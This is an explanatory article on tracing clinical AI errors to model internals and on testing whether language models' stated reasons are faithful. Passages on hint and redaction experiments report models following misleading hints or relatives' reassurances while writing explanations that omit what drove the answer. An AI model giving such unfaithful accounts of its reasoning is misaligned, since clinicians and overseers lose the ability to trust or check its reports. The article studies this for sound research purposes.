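# Explaining a clinical AI system's errors from its internal representations

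## Clinical errors and what happens inside a model

Clinical AI systems take in information about a patient and return a judgement that a clinician would otherwise make, such as how urgent a problem is or which disease explains it. Some of their mistakes are dangerous. ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises people on how soon they need care. In one set of test cases, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours. Ketoacidosis is a complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. It can be fatal if untreated, and patients who have it should go to an emergency department at once. Explaining such an error from the system's internal representations means tracing it to the numbers the system computed between reading the patient's description and giving the advice.

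The test cases come from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a *Nature Medicine* study of how well the tool sorts patients by urgency. Clinicians wrote 60 short patient descriptions, or vignettes, across 21 clinical fields. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai ran each one under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. For true emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough 52 percent of the time, although it handled textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis correctly. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health.

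In another vignette, the patient had symptoms that fitted early respiratory failure. According to DHInsights, ChatGPT Health described the danger in its written explanation but then advised the patient to wait. The explanation and the advice therefore give opposite impressions of whether the system had recognized the danger.

### The systems and their accuracy

Most of the systems discussed here are language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them to answer questions about triage or diagnosis. Other systems are image classifiers, which take a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole and return a score for each finding on a fixed list. Report generators combine an image model with a language model to write the paragraph that a radiologist would have written about the same sort of image.

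The best of these systems are now very accurate, which changes what an error means. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science* and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of these cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians with access to textbooks and online references and 22 percent for physicians without it. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent, against 47 percent.

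*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how the simulation runs. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and, unlike in a multiple-choice test, must then ask questions and order tests by name. A second language model holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the request is specific enough. If the system orders a test that the published case never mentioned, the second model makes up a result consistent with the rest of the case, because replying "not available" had revealed which lines of inquiry the case did not follow. A third language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counts as correct, on the reasoning that treatment would stay largely the same.

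The physicians in the comparison were generalists working alone, not specialist teams, and the cases were simulations, so the scores don't directly measure patient outcomes. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the next step, a planned study testing triage in the waiting room at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers from that hospital and Harvard Medical School have already tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency department cases, and Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that it matched and often outperformed doctors.

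Triage results follow a similar pattern. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* benchmarked models on patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 7 of 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14 and Grok 4.1 in 20. Among the 50 responses to high-risk cases, the counts were 4, 8 and 11. The overall rates are far below the 52 percent for ChatGPT Health, though the vignettes differ and the 52 percent covers only emergencies.

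Even clinical AI systems that often do better than the doctors they are compared with make errors. MAI-DxO got roughly 50 of the 304 hard cases wrong. These errors are hard to handle because a clinician who disagrees with the system can no longer assume that the system is wrong. A reason that the clinician could check would help a good deal.

### Layers, activations and features

A neural network computes its answer in stages, called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds up the products and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for one piece of input is called an activation. In a language model, the pieces are tokens (words or parts of words), and every layer computes an activation for every token. In many image models, the pieces are small patches of the image.

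A toy network shows the arithmetic. All its numbers are invented. Its input is three numbers that record whether the patient has great thirst, vomiting or a drooping face, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its one inner layer has three units:

- Unit A uses the weights 0.9, 0.6 and −0.5.
- Unit B uses 0.2, −0.4 and 1.0.
- Unit C uses 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

A unit outputs zero if its sum is negative. For a patient with thirst and vomiting, unit A outputs 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, unit B's sum is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so it outputs 0, and unit C outputs 1.0. The activation is (1.5, 0, 1.0). For a patient whose only symptom is a drooping face, it is (0, 1.0, 0.5).

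Suppose a researcher finds that the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) in this space of activations is associated with metabolic crises such as ketoacidosis. The researcher scores a patient along this direction by multiplying each of the patient's activations by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The first patient scores 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.8, and the second scores 0.3. A direction or unit that responds to one recognisable concept in this way is called a feature. Information about the patient that the activations carry is called an internal representation.

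The last step of the toy network weights the activation's three units by 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1, adds the results, and recommends the emergency department if the total is above 1.

| | Thirst and vomiting | Drooping face |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Activation | (1.5, 0, 1.0) | (0, 1.0, 0.5) |
| Reading along the "metabolic crisis" direction | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Urgency total | 0.4 | 1.55 |
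| Advice | wait | emergency department |

Like ChatGPT Health, the toy network gets the stroke right and the ketoacidosis wrong, but in the toy network we can see why. Its activation contains a strong sign of a metabolic crisis, but the last step gives almost no weight to the units that carry it. If units A and C had ignored thirst and vomiting, the activation would have held no trace of the crisis, and the network would still have advised waiting. The two versions make the same mistake when judged only by their advice. Changing how the last step uses the information in the activation could repair the first version but not the second, which never extracted that information. Whether ChatGPT Health resembles either version is unknown, since outside researchers cannot access its activations.

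Real networks are harder to read because an activation in a large language model has thousands of numbers, and its directions are not labelled. In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain that a concept such as "heart failure" is spread over many units, each of which also helps encode other concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions with tools such as probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from activations, and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. According to Metzger and colleagues, a model's internal features might show whether it recommended an unsafe drug because it ignored an allergy recorded in the prompt or because it learned a false association in training.

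### Chain of thought, and the difference between faithful and plausible

A language model can also explain its own answer, which seems a much easier way to find the cause of an error, but the explanation may not reflect how the model produced the answer. Chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so steps written before the answer can influence it. However, nothing in this procedure forces the answer to depend on those steps, and an explanation written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it.

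In the version of MAI-DxO that Nori and colleagues describe, a single language model plays five doctors in turn. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth tracks costs, and a fifth checks for consistency. The transcript reads like a case conference, but it does not show on its own whether the final diagnosis depended on the discussion before it.

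In 2020, language processing researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the model's output, and plausible if it convinces its reader. An explanation can have either property without the other, and neither depends on whether the model's answer was right.

In the Mount Sinai study, some vignettes included family or friends who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases this shifted the advice, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds of a shift were about twelve times as high (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6). For example, a patient with worsening asthma might have a brother who remarks that she always makes a fuss. The model advises an appointment tomorrow and explains that she can speak in full sentences and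 has no fever. Both observations are true, and a doctor might well cite them. But if the model would have told her to seek care immediately without the brother's remark, its explanation omits what tipped the decision. The explanation is then plausible but unfaithful, and someone who reads only the explanation can't tell.

The asthma patient is invented, but language models do write explanations of this kind. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a line to medical exam questions stating that a particular option was correct. All three commercial models usually followed the hint even when it pointed to a wrong option, and two almost never mentioned it in their explanations. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. For example, "The score fell because this film has a different label in the corner" might accurately describe what an image classifier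 did, but a radiologist would find it absurd.

### Counting the errors

Experiments on clinical errors report their results in a few standard measures. Suppose that 200 people consult a triage system and that 50 of them have an emergency. (These counts are also invented.)

| | Emergency | Not an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| System advises emergency care | 40 | 15 |
| System advises waiting | 10 | 135 |
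| Total | 50 | 150 |

Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that the system catches, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it does not flag as emergencies, here 135 of 150, or 90 percent. The ten people in the "waiting" row of the first column are the missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52 percent of the emergencies in its test, so its sensitivity was 48 percent.

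Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, can hide misses. The system in the table has an accuracy of 87.5 percent, but one that told everybody to wait would reach 75 percent with a sensitivity of zero. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six language models had an overall accuracy of 89 percent on 50 vignettes, 25 of which needed immediate emergency care. A rule that sent every patient to the emergency department would have had an accuracy of 50 percent, with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero.

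Many systems produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more emergencies but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate emergencies from other cases across all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-emergency, with ties counting half. Suppose three emergencies have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other cases have scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The emergency has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

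AUROC does not depend on where the cut-off is set, which matters when comparing a number that describes a model's activations with one that describes its advice. If the cut-off in the small example were 0.8, the system would catch only one emergency in three, but the AUROC would still be 0.83. A probe can therefore separate emergencies from other cases very well while the model's advice misses half of the emergencies. This gap suggests that the information was present, but it does not show why the advice went wrong.

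### The question

There are several plausible explanations for why ChatGPT Health told a patient with ketoacidosis to wait. The model may have failed to connect the symptoms with the disease, made the connection but given it too little weight, or given too much weight to a reassuring remark. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and at most a few can be true of a given case. The questions are whether the model, or a tool that reads its activations, can identify the right explanation, and whether a person can check that explanation independently. Checking matters because a language model will nearly always give a reason when asked, whether or not the reason is true.

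## What an explanation of an error has to show

### Why this answer and not the right one

An explanation of an error has to name something that favoured the wrong answer over the right one. The patient with ketoacidosis reported thirst and vomiting, which may be why ChatGPT Health gave the advice to wait, but these symptoms don't explain the error because the correct advice would have rested on them too. Explaining an error means answering what philosophers call a contrastive question, which asks why one thing happened rather than a stated alternative.

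An explanation can also name a cause that is too specific. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would not have pecked at a scarlet target. Similarly, "the model advised waiting because the brother said she always makes a fuss" suggests that those particular words mattered. If any reassuring remark would have had the same effect, filtering out that phrase will prevent almost none of these errors.

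Language models offer a natural measure of the contrast. Before a model produces a token, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The margin between two one-token answers is

m = logit(correct answer) − logit(wrong answer),

which equals log P(correct) − log P(wrong). Anything that raises both answers equally cancels out. If "emergency" has a logit of 5 and "tomorrow" has 6, the margin is −1. A change that raises them to 7 and 8 leaves the margin at −1, so it has no bearing on the error, however much it affects the activations.

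### Five places where a miss can arise

A miss can arise at five places between the patient's description and the recorded result, and each would leave different evidence. For the ketoacidosis patient they are:

- The finding was never encoded. No probe at any layer can recover, for example, that the patient is breathing fast and deeply.
- The finding was encoded but not linked to the diagnosis. Probes recover the thirst, the vomiting and the breathing, but nothing in the activations separates this patient from one with a stomach infection. Naming the diagnosis in the prompt corrects the advice.
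- The diagnosis was represented but outweighed. A probe recovers ketoacidosis, and the advice becomes correct when researchers strengthen that representation or remove a competing influence, such as a relative's reassurance.
- The decision was lost in the wording. The margin favours emergency care, but the text recommends something weaker. A one-word answer format brings out the correct advice without adding false alarms.
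- The scoring misread the answer. A clinician who rereads the output finds the right advice in it, or finds that the reference answer was wrong.

A clinician would reason from a finding, such as a lesion, to a diagnosis, but a network need not. *DrVD-Bench* (2025), a test of medical image models, found that many models were better at naming the disease than at recognising the lesion that should support the diagnosis. On CT scans, OpenAI's o3 got 28 percent of the lesion questions right and 52 percent of the diagnoses. A correct diagnosis therefore doesn't show that the model used the finding.

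An experiment on chest X-rays shows how far researchers can narrow down where a model fails. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five models yes-or-no questions about single findings, including pneumothorax, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B detected none of the 432 pneumothorax cases, while Lingshu-7B detected 67 percent of them and MedGemma-4B 38 percent. Qwen's average margin on these films was −3.91, which makes "no" about fifty times as probable as "yes".

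The scoring could have been at fault, because the labels came from radiology reports and some films showed patients whose pneumothorax had already been drained. Kale and Bajwa therefore repeated the test on a second dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax. Both models again missed all 432, including the 144 largest.

The next possible cause was the wording of the prompt. Qwen never answered "yes" for a pneumothorax under any of four prompt formats. When HuatuoGPT had to answer in one word, its sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 0.2 to 79 percent, but its false alarm rate rose by about as much, so the format had only made it more likely to answer "yes" whether or not a nodule was present. For pneumothorax, sensitivity reached only 6 percent.

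A linear probe recovered pneumothorax from the models' internal states, so the finding was not simply missing. Kale and Bajwa attribute the failure partly to a weaker representation and partly to suppression at the output. The probe result supports the first explanation better than suppression. It shows that a classifier trained on labelled films can extract the information, but the models may never have linked that information to the word "pneumothorax". Researchers would need to intervene on the activations to tell whether the link was missing or overridden.

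MedGemma missed cases in a different way. Its average margin on films with a pneumothorax was also negative, at −3.19, but its margins distinguished these films from those without the condition (AUROC 0.795). Much of the information about the condition therefore reached its output, and a lower cut-off would have caught more cases.

*MedProb* (2026) describes questions on which both prompting and probing failed, such as whether a brain lesion lights up in a ring on an MRI scan, and concludes that the models had not encoded the distinction. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different probe might have found the distinction. *CRAFT* (2026) examined cases in which one misleading sentence overrode a correct diagnosis from the image. Removing certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, sharply reduced this effect and barely changed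 performance on cases without a misleading sentence. This is good evidence that the model could make the diagnosis but the misleading sentence outweighed it.

Scoring can go wrong in interpretability experiments too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) counted an answer as "Einstein" only if the text began with that word, so "Albert Einstein was born..." did not count.

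### Tests of an explanation

Take the invented asthma patient from the previous section, and suppose the proposed explanation is that her brother's remark outweighed the signs of a severe attack. It can face six tests:

- Accuracy: what it states is true. The remark is in the prompt, and the activations do carry the signs of a severe attack.
- Causal necessity: without the remark, the model would have sent her to the emergency department.
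- Causal sufficiency: adding such a remark to the description of a similar patient, whom the model had handled correctly, produces the same error.
- Completeness: nothing else of importance tipped the decision.
- Prediction: the explanation identifies in advance which new patients the model will get wrong.
- Readability: a clinician can understand it well enough to use it.

Researchers can apply the causal tests to activations as well as to text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Noising puts an activation from an altered input into a normal run, and tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts the normal activation into a run on the altered input, and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

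Many real features contribute to a model's answer without being necessary for it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small, an old language model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some features responded strongly to one particular name. Removing one of these features lowered the margin by about 0.7, compared with an average margin of 3.73. With fifteen of them removed at once, the model was still correct on 98 percent of prompts.

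Munigety also shows why an explanation needs testing on new cases. When the sentences used unfamiliar names or phrasing, the features often responded as before, but removing them had much less effect. Similarly, a feature that explains misses at one hospital could keep responding to the right patients at another hospital but no longer influence the advice.

The more complete an explanation is, the harder it is to understand. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical standards, cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for all the causally important factors and how they relate, rather than every internal calculation. Their criteria also include soundness, meaning correct reasoning, but they allow that a model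 can itself reason incorrectly. That allowance is essential for explaining errors, since a faithful account of a mistake will often describe bad reasoning.

### When two causes each suffice

The necessity test can miss causes of an error. Suppose two models answer "panic attack" for a patient who has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The patient's record mentions a history of anxiety and tingling fingers. In both models, the other symptoms put embolism 2 points ahead, and anxiety and tingling are each worth 3 points for panic attack. One model adds the points for the two findings, while the other counts only the stronger finding. The table gives embolism's margin over panic attack, using invented numbers.

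| Findings left in the record | Margin, adding model | Margin, strongest-only model | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and tingling | −4 | −1 | panic attack |
| Anxiety only | −1 | −1 | panic attack |
| Tingling only | −1 | −1 | panic attack |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | pulmonary embolism |

Deleting either finding alone doesn't correct the wrong answer, so anyone who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither caused the error. But deleting both corrects it, and adding either one to a record that has neither brings the error back. Deleting one finding raises the margin from −4 to −1 in the adding model, which hints at the finding's effect, but doesn't change the margin in the strongest-only model.

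Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, which most interpretability methods rely on. Under this definition, an event E depends on C if E would have happened with C and would not have happened without it. Anxiety and tingling each fail the second condition, because E would still have happened with only the other present.

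The remedy is to remove findings in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two findings have 4 possible subsets, 12 have 4,096, and 30 have more than a billion. Yavuz took groups of 12 neurons (single units) in three small language models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one example, the right answer to a riddle was Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and a model had to identify the hero, Simba, as an intermediate step. Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from a question about the main character changed the answer to "Simba", and in one model overwriting four of the 12 was enough.

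Across the three models, overwriting the full group reversed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds for clinical models, one-at-a-time tests will be least reliable in borderline cases, which is where relatives' remarks shifted ChatGPT Health's advice.

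In a chain of causes, each event can cause the next without the first causing the last. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he did not survive because of the boulder. Similarly, an explanation might claim that a remark lowered a model's suspicion, that the lower suspicion changed which tests it ordered, and that those tests led to the wrong diagnosis. Each of these claims could be confirmed even though the remark made no difference to the diagnosis, so the remark's effect on the diagnosis has to be checked separately.

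### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also test a whole explanation at once. In Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction, an explanation is a small causal model with readable variables that describes the network at a high level. For the asthma patient, let S be 1 if the signs of a severe attack are present, and let R be 1 if someone has played the symptoms down. The explanation is that the network advises emergency care if S = 1 and R = 0, and waiting otherwise.

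The researcher then proposes where the network holds each variable, for instance R in a certain direction of one layer's activations, and tests the proposal with swaps called interchange interventions:

1. Run the network on a base patient with severe signs and a reassuring brother. It advises waiting.
2. Run it on a source patient without any such remark, and record the part of the activation that supposedly holds R.
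3. Run the base patient again, overwriting that part with the recorded values.
4. Compare the new advice with the story's prediction. R is now 0 and S is still 1, so the network should advise emergency care.

Over N swaps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

IIA = (1/N) × Σ 1[yᵢ = hᵢ],

where yᵢ is the network's output after swap i, hᵢ is the output the story predicts, and 1[...] is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. An exact abstraction requires agreement on every permitted swap, for the story's intermediate variables as well as its output. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network whose weights they set by hand to follow a simple algorithm for comparing pairs of shapes. With trained networks, researchers usually have to settle for an approximate match.

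IIA can be high even when the researcher has picked a part of the activation that has no influence on the advice. In the asthma story, S and R have four combinations, which give 16 pairs of base and source patients. Swapping R should change the advice in only four pairs, where the base patient has severe signs and the source patient differs on the remark. Suppose the network's advice fits the story when nothing is swapped. Swapping such a part never changes the advice, so the result still matches the story in the other 12 pairs, and the IIA is 75 percent. The informative score is the one for the four swaps that should change the advice, which is zero here.

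### When several mechanisms pass

Even a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every sub-network that might compute XOR on its own.

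Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent readings of what its units computed. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 placements with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the search on networks of different sizes, fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one such placement, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading.

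Overdetermination is one source of the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which a network copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit reproduces the behaviour perfectly when the other is removed, so the circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all pass the removal test. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out "B alone", because the network outputs 1 while "B alone" predicts 0. The matching test on B rules out "A alone", leaving only "both". Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which tests will distinguish between the candidates.

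An explanation can also appear to fit a network because the method of matching them is too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation between activations and variables can match any network to any algorithm. They reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. IIA is therefore evidence for an explanation only if the translation is restricted, for example to linear directions, and that restriction is itself an assumption about how networks store information.

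Real models might have fewer competing explanations than toy ones. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several tasks at once, and language models learn many. Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different but worked almost equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

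Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports a less reassuring result, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John as Munigety. He analysed GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published tools, and turned each resulting circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two analyses gave different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. With circuit size held fixed, analyses still disagreed about the layers 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The circuits contained real information, but not enough for two competent auditors to count on reaching the same conclusion. What the circuits computed was almost uncorrelated, so they were not different versions of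 one mechanism. Neither Munigety's experiment nor Mahale's used a clinical task.

Given these results, an auditor can't present a circuit as *the* mechanism behind a clinical error just because it passed the usual tests. Tests can still eliminate explanations, as the second X-ray dataset ruled out bad labels as the cause, and the auditor can report what all the remaining explanations have in common. The auditor can also report whether deleting her brother's remark changes the advice for the asthma patient, because that is a fact about inputs and outputs and holds whichever circuit produced the advice.

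Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to predict a system's behaviour or help people control it. Two explanations that predict the same misses and lead to the same repair are equally useful to a hospital. If they lead to different repairs, one way to choose between them is to test both repairs on new patients' records.

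## Tests of the reasons that clinical language models state

A clinician who wants to know why a language model missed a diagnosis can start by reading the reasons it gave. Many developers rely on these reasons. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 papers that used chain of thought and found that 14 of the 35 on medical AI treated the chain as an account of how the model reached its answer.

Researchers can test stated reasons without seeing a model's activations by changing the text the model reads and checking whether its answer changes. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults that such tests can find. An explanation may omit something that influenced the answer or cite something that did not. The invented asthma explanation omits the brother's remark. It also has the second fault if the model would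 have given the same advice without knowing that the patient could speak in full sentences.

Few studies have run these tests on clinical questions. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviewed ways of assessing clinical reasoning and found that faithfulness was the weakest area, with only one study that removed evidence to see whether it mattered. A few more such studies exist, but nearly all of them use exam questions rather than patients' records, and many of the models they tested are now at least a generation old.

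### Hints that explanations leave out

To find what an explanation omits, researchers add to the prompt something they know will influence the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues ran the hint test mentioned above on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without a hint, the models answered 87 to 91 percent correctly. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT chose it 74 percent of the time, Claude 80 percent and Gemini 85 percent. Gemini's accuracy fell from 87 to 13 percent.

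Each model also explained its answer in two to four sentences. A program searched these explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint". It found no such phrases in ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations, but 51 of Claude's 100 explanations mentioned the wrong hint. Claude followed the hint about 80 percent of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned it, so acknowledging the hint didn't help the model resist it. An acknowledgement might still help readers, who would know to discount the answer.

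This is good evidence that the hint caused the errors, because nothing else in the prompt changed and the answers moved to the option the hint named, which random instability would not produce. It is weaker evidence about clinical use, because a person who writes "the correct answer is B" may well know the answer, and a model that follows such a line is partly following instructions. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) uses a more realistic design, in which a language model plays a patient with a wrong belief about the diagnosis. Nine other models play the clinician and rank the possible diagnoses after every turn. The beliefs vary in how wrong they are.

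Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a larger hint test in *MedOmni-45°*. They wrote 14 misleading versions of each of 1,804 medical questions, with seven kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an appeal to clinical guidelines and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and people checked some of its judgements. Of the seven models tested, GPT-4o had the highest accuracy without hints, at 83 percent, but its faithfulness score was 20 to 30 percent. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, scored as high as 84 percent for faithfulness.

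These scores are probably percentages of the cases in which a model switched to the hinted option, although the published formula divides by all cases. The formula counts the cases in which the model both switched and acknowledged the hint. If a model switches on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 24 of those, the formula gives 24 percent, while dividing by the switches alone gives 80 percent. QwQ-32B could hardly have reached its score of 84 percent under the published formula, because it resisted hints better than average.

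This difference affects one of the main findings. Hints that referred to the model's earlier answer rarely changed the final answer, but faithfulness under these hints averaged less than 10 percent, which Ji and colleagues consider a safety risk. Under the published formula, a model that rarely changes its answer gets a low score no matter how often it acknowledges the hint. If the scores are instead percentages of the changed answers, they are based on few cases.

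Some irrelevant cues have no effect on a model's answers. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B, followed by a question whose right answer was a different option. The models picked B only 1 or 2 percent of the time. In older experiments that Barez and colleagues review, a similar trick had cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percent. None of the explanations in the newer test mentioned the position of the answers, but leaving out a cue is a fault only if the cue had an effect, and here it had none.

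### Deleting the evidence that an explanation cites

One test for false citations removes the evidence a model cites and checks whether its answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues asked models to give up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quotation at a time in the question with the word "redacted" and asked again. Redacting the quotation changed the answer for 10 percent of ChatGPT's steps, 11 percent of Gemini's and 12 percent of Claude's.

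The redactions were in the question, although the study describes them as removing steps from the chain of thought. The experiment therefore tests whether the cited evidence affected the answer, not whether the model needed its written reasoning. The first can be true without the second, because a model might rely on a patient's silver hair to reach a diagnosis and then write a paragraph about it that had no further effect.

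Single redactions also miss some of the evidence that a model used. In the study's example, a six-month-old boy has silver hair, repeated infections and large vacuoles in his white blood cells, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. One redaction removed "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. The redaction removed no information, so an unchanged answer does not show whether the infections mattered. Even without the repetition, the hair and the blood smear might have been enough for the diagnosis, which is another case of overdetermination.

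Redactions turned 5 percent of ChatGPT's right answers wrong but 31 percent of its wrong answers right, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Afolabi and colleagues also take this pattern as likely evidence, though not proof, that the cited steps did not drive the answers. This inference is doubtful for two reasons.

The percentages have very different bases. ChatGPT answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 incorrectly, so 5 percent of the right answers is about 4.6 questions and 31 percent of the wrong ones is about 2.5. For all three models, redaction spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. The corrected answers matter more for explaining errors. If redacting a quotation turns a wrong answer into the right one, the quoted evidence was necessary for the mistake, and the model's explanation correctly named one of its causes, which is what a clinician would want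 from an explanation. But each model gave only 8 to 14 wrong answers, too few to establish how often this happens.

### Why wrong answers seem better explained

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model cited up to five clinical concepts, and the researchers deleted each concept from the question in turn. Their Causal Faithfulness Score for model m on question q is

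CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|,

where C is the set of cited concepts and A is the model's answer. The score is simply the share of cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer.

One question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart, whose mother took lithium and had an alcohol use disorder. It asks what further tests would most likely show. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone and cited five reasons: the facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder that can cause all the baby's abnormalities) and hypoparathyroidism. Deleting the facial features did not change the answer, but deleting the heart defect changed it to the "double bubble" sign of a blocked bowel. Bolla and colleagues counted three of the five reasons as causal (the heart defect, DiGeorge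 syndrome and hypoparathyroidism), for a score of 0.60.

It is unclear what the last two deletions removed, because the published version of the case does not mention DiGeorge syndrome and refers to hypoparathyroidism only in the answer option "Low PTH". If a deletion removed nothing, the answer changed because the model is unstable, but if it removed that option, the model could no longer give its original answer.

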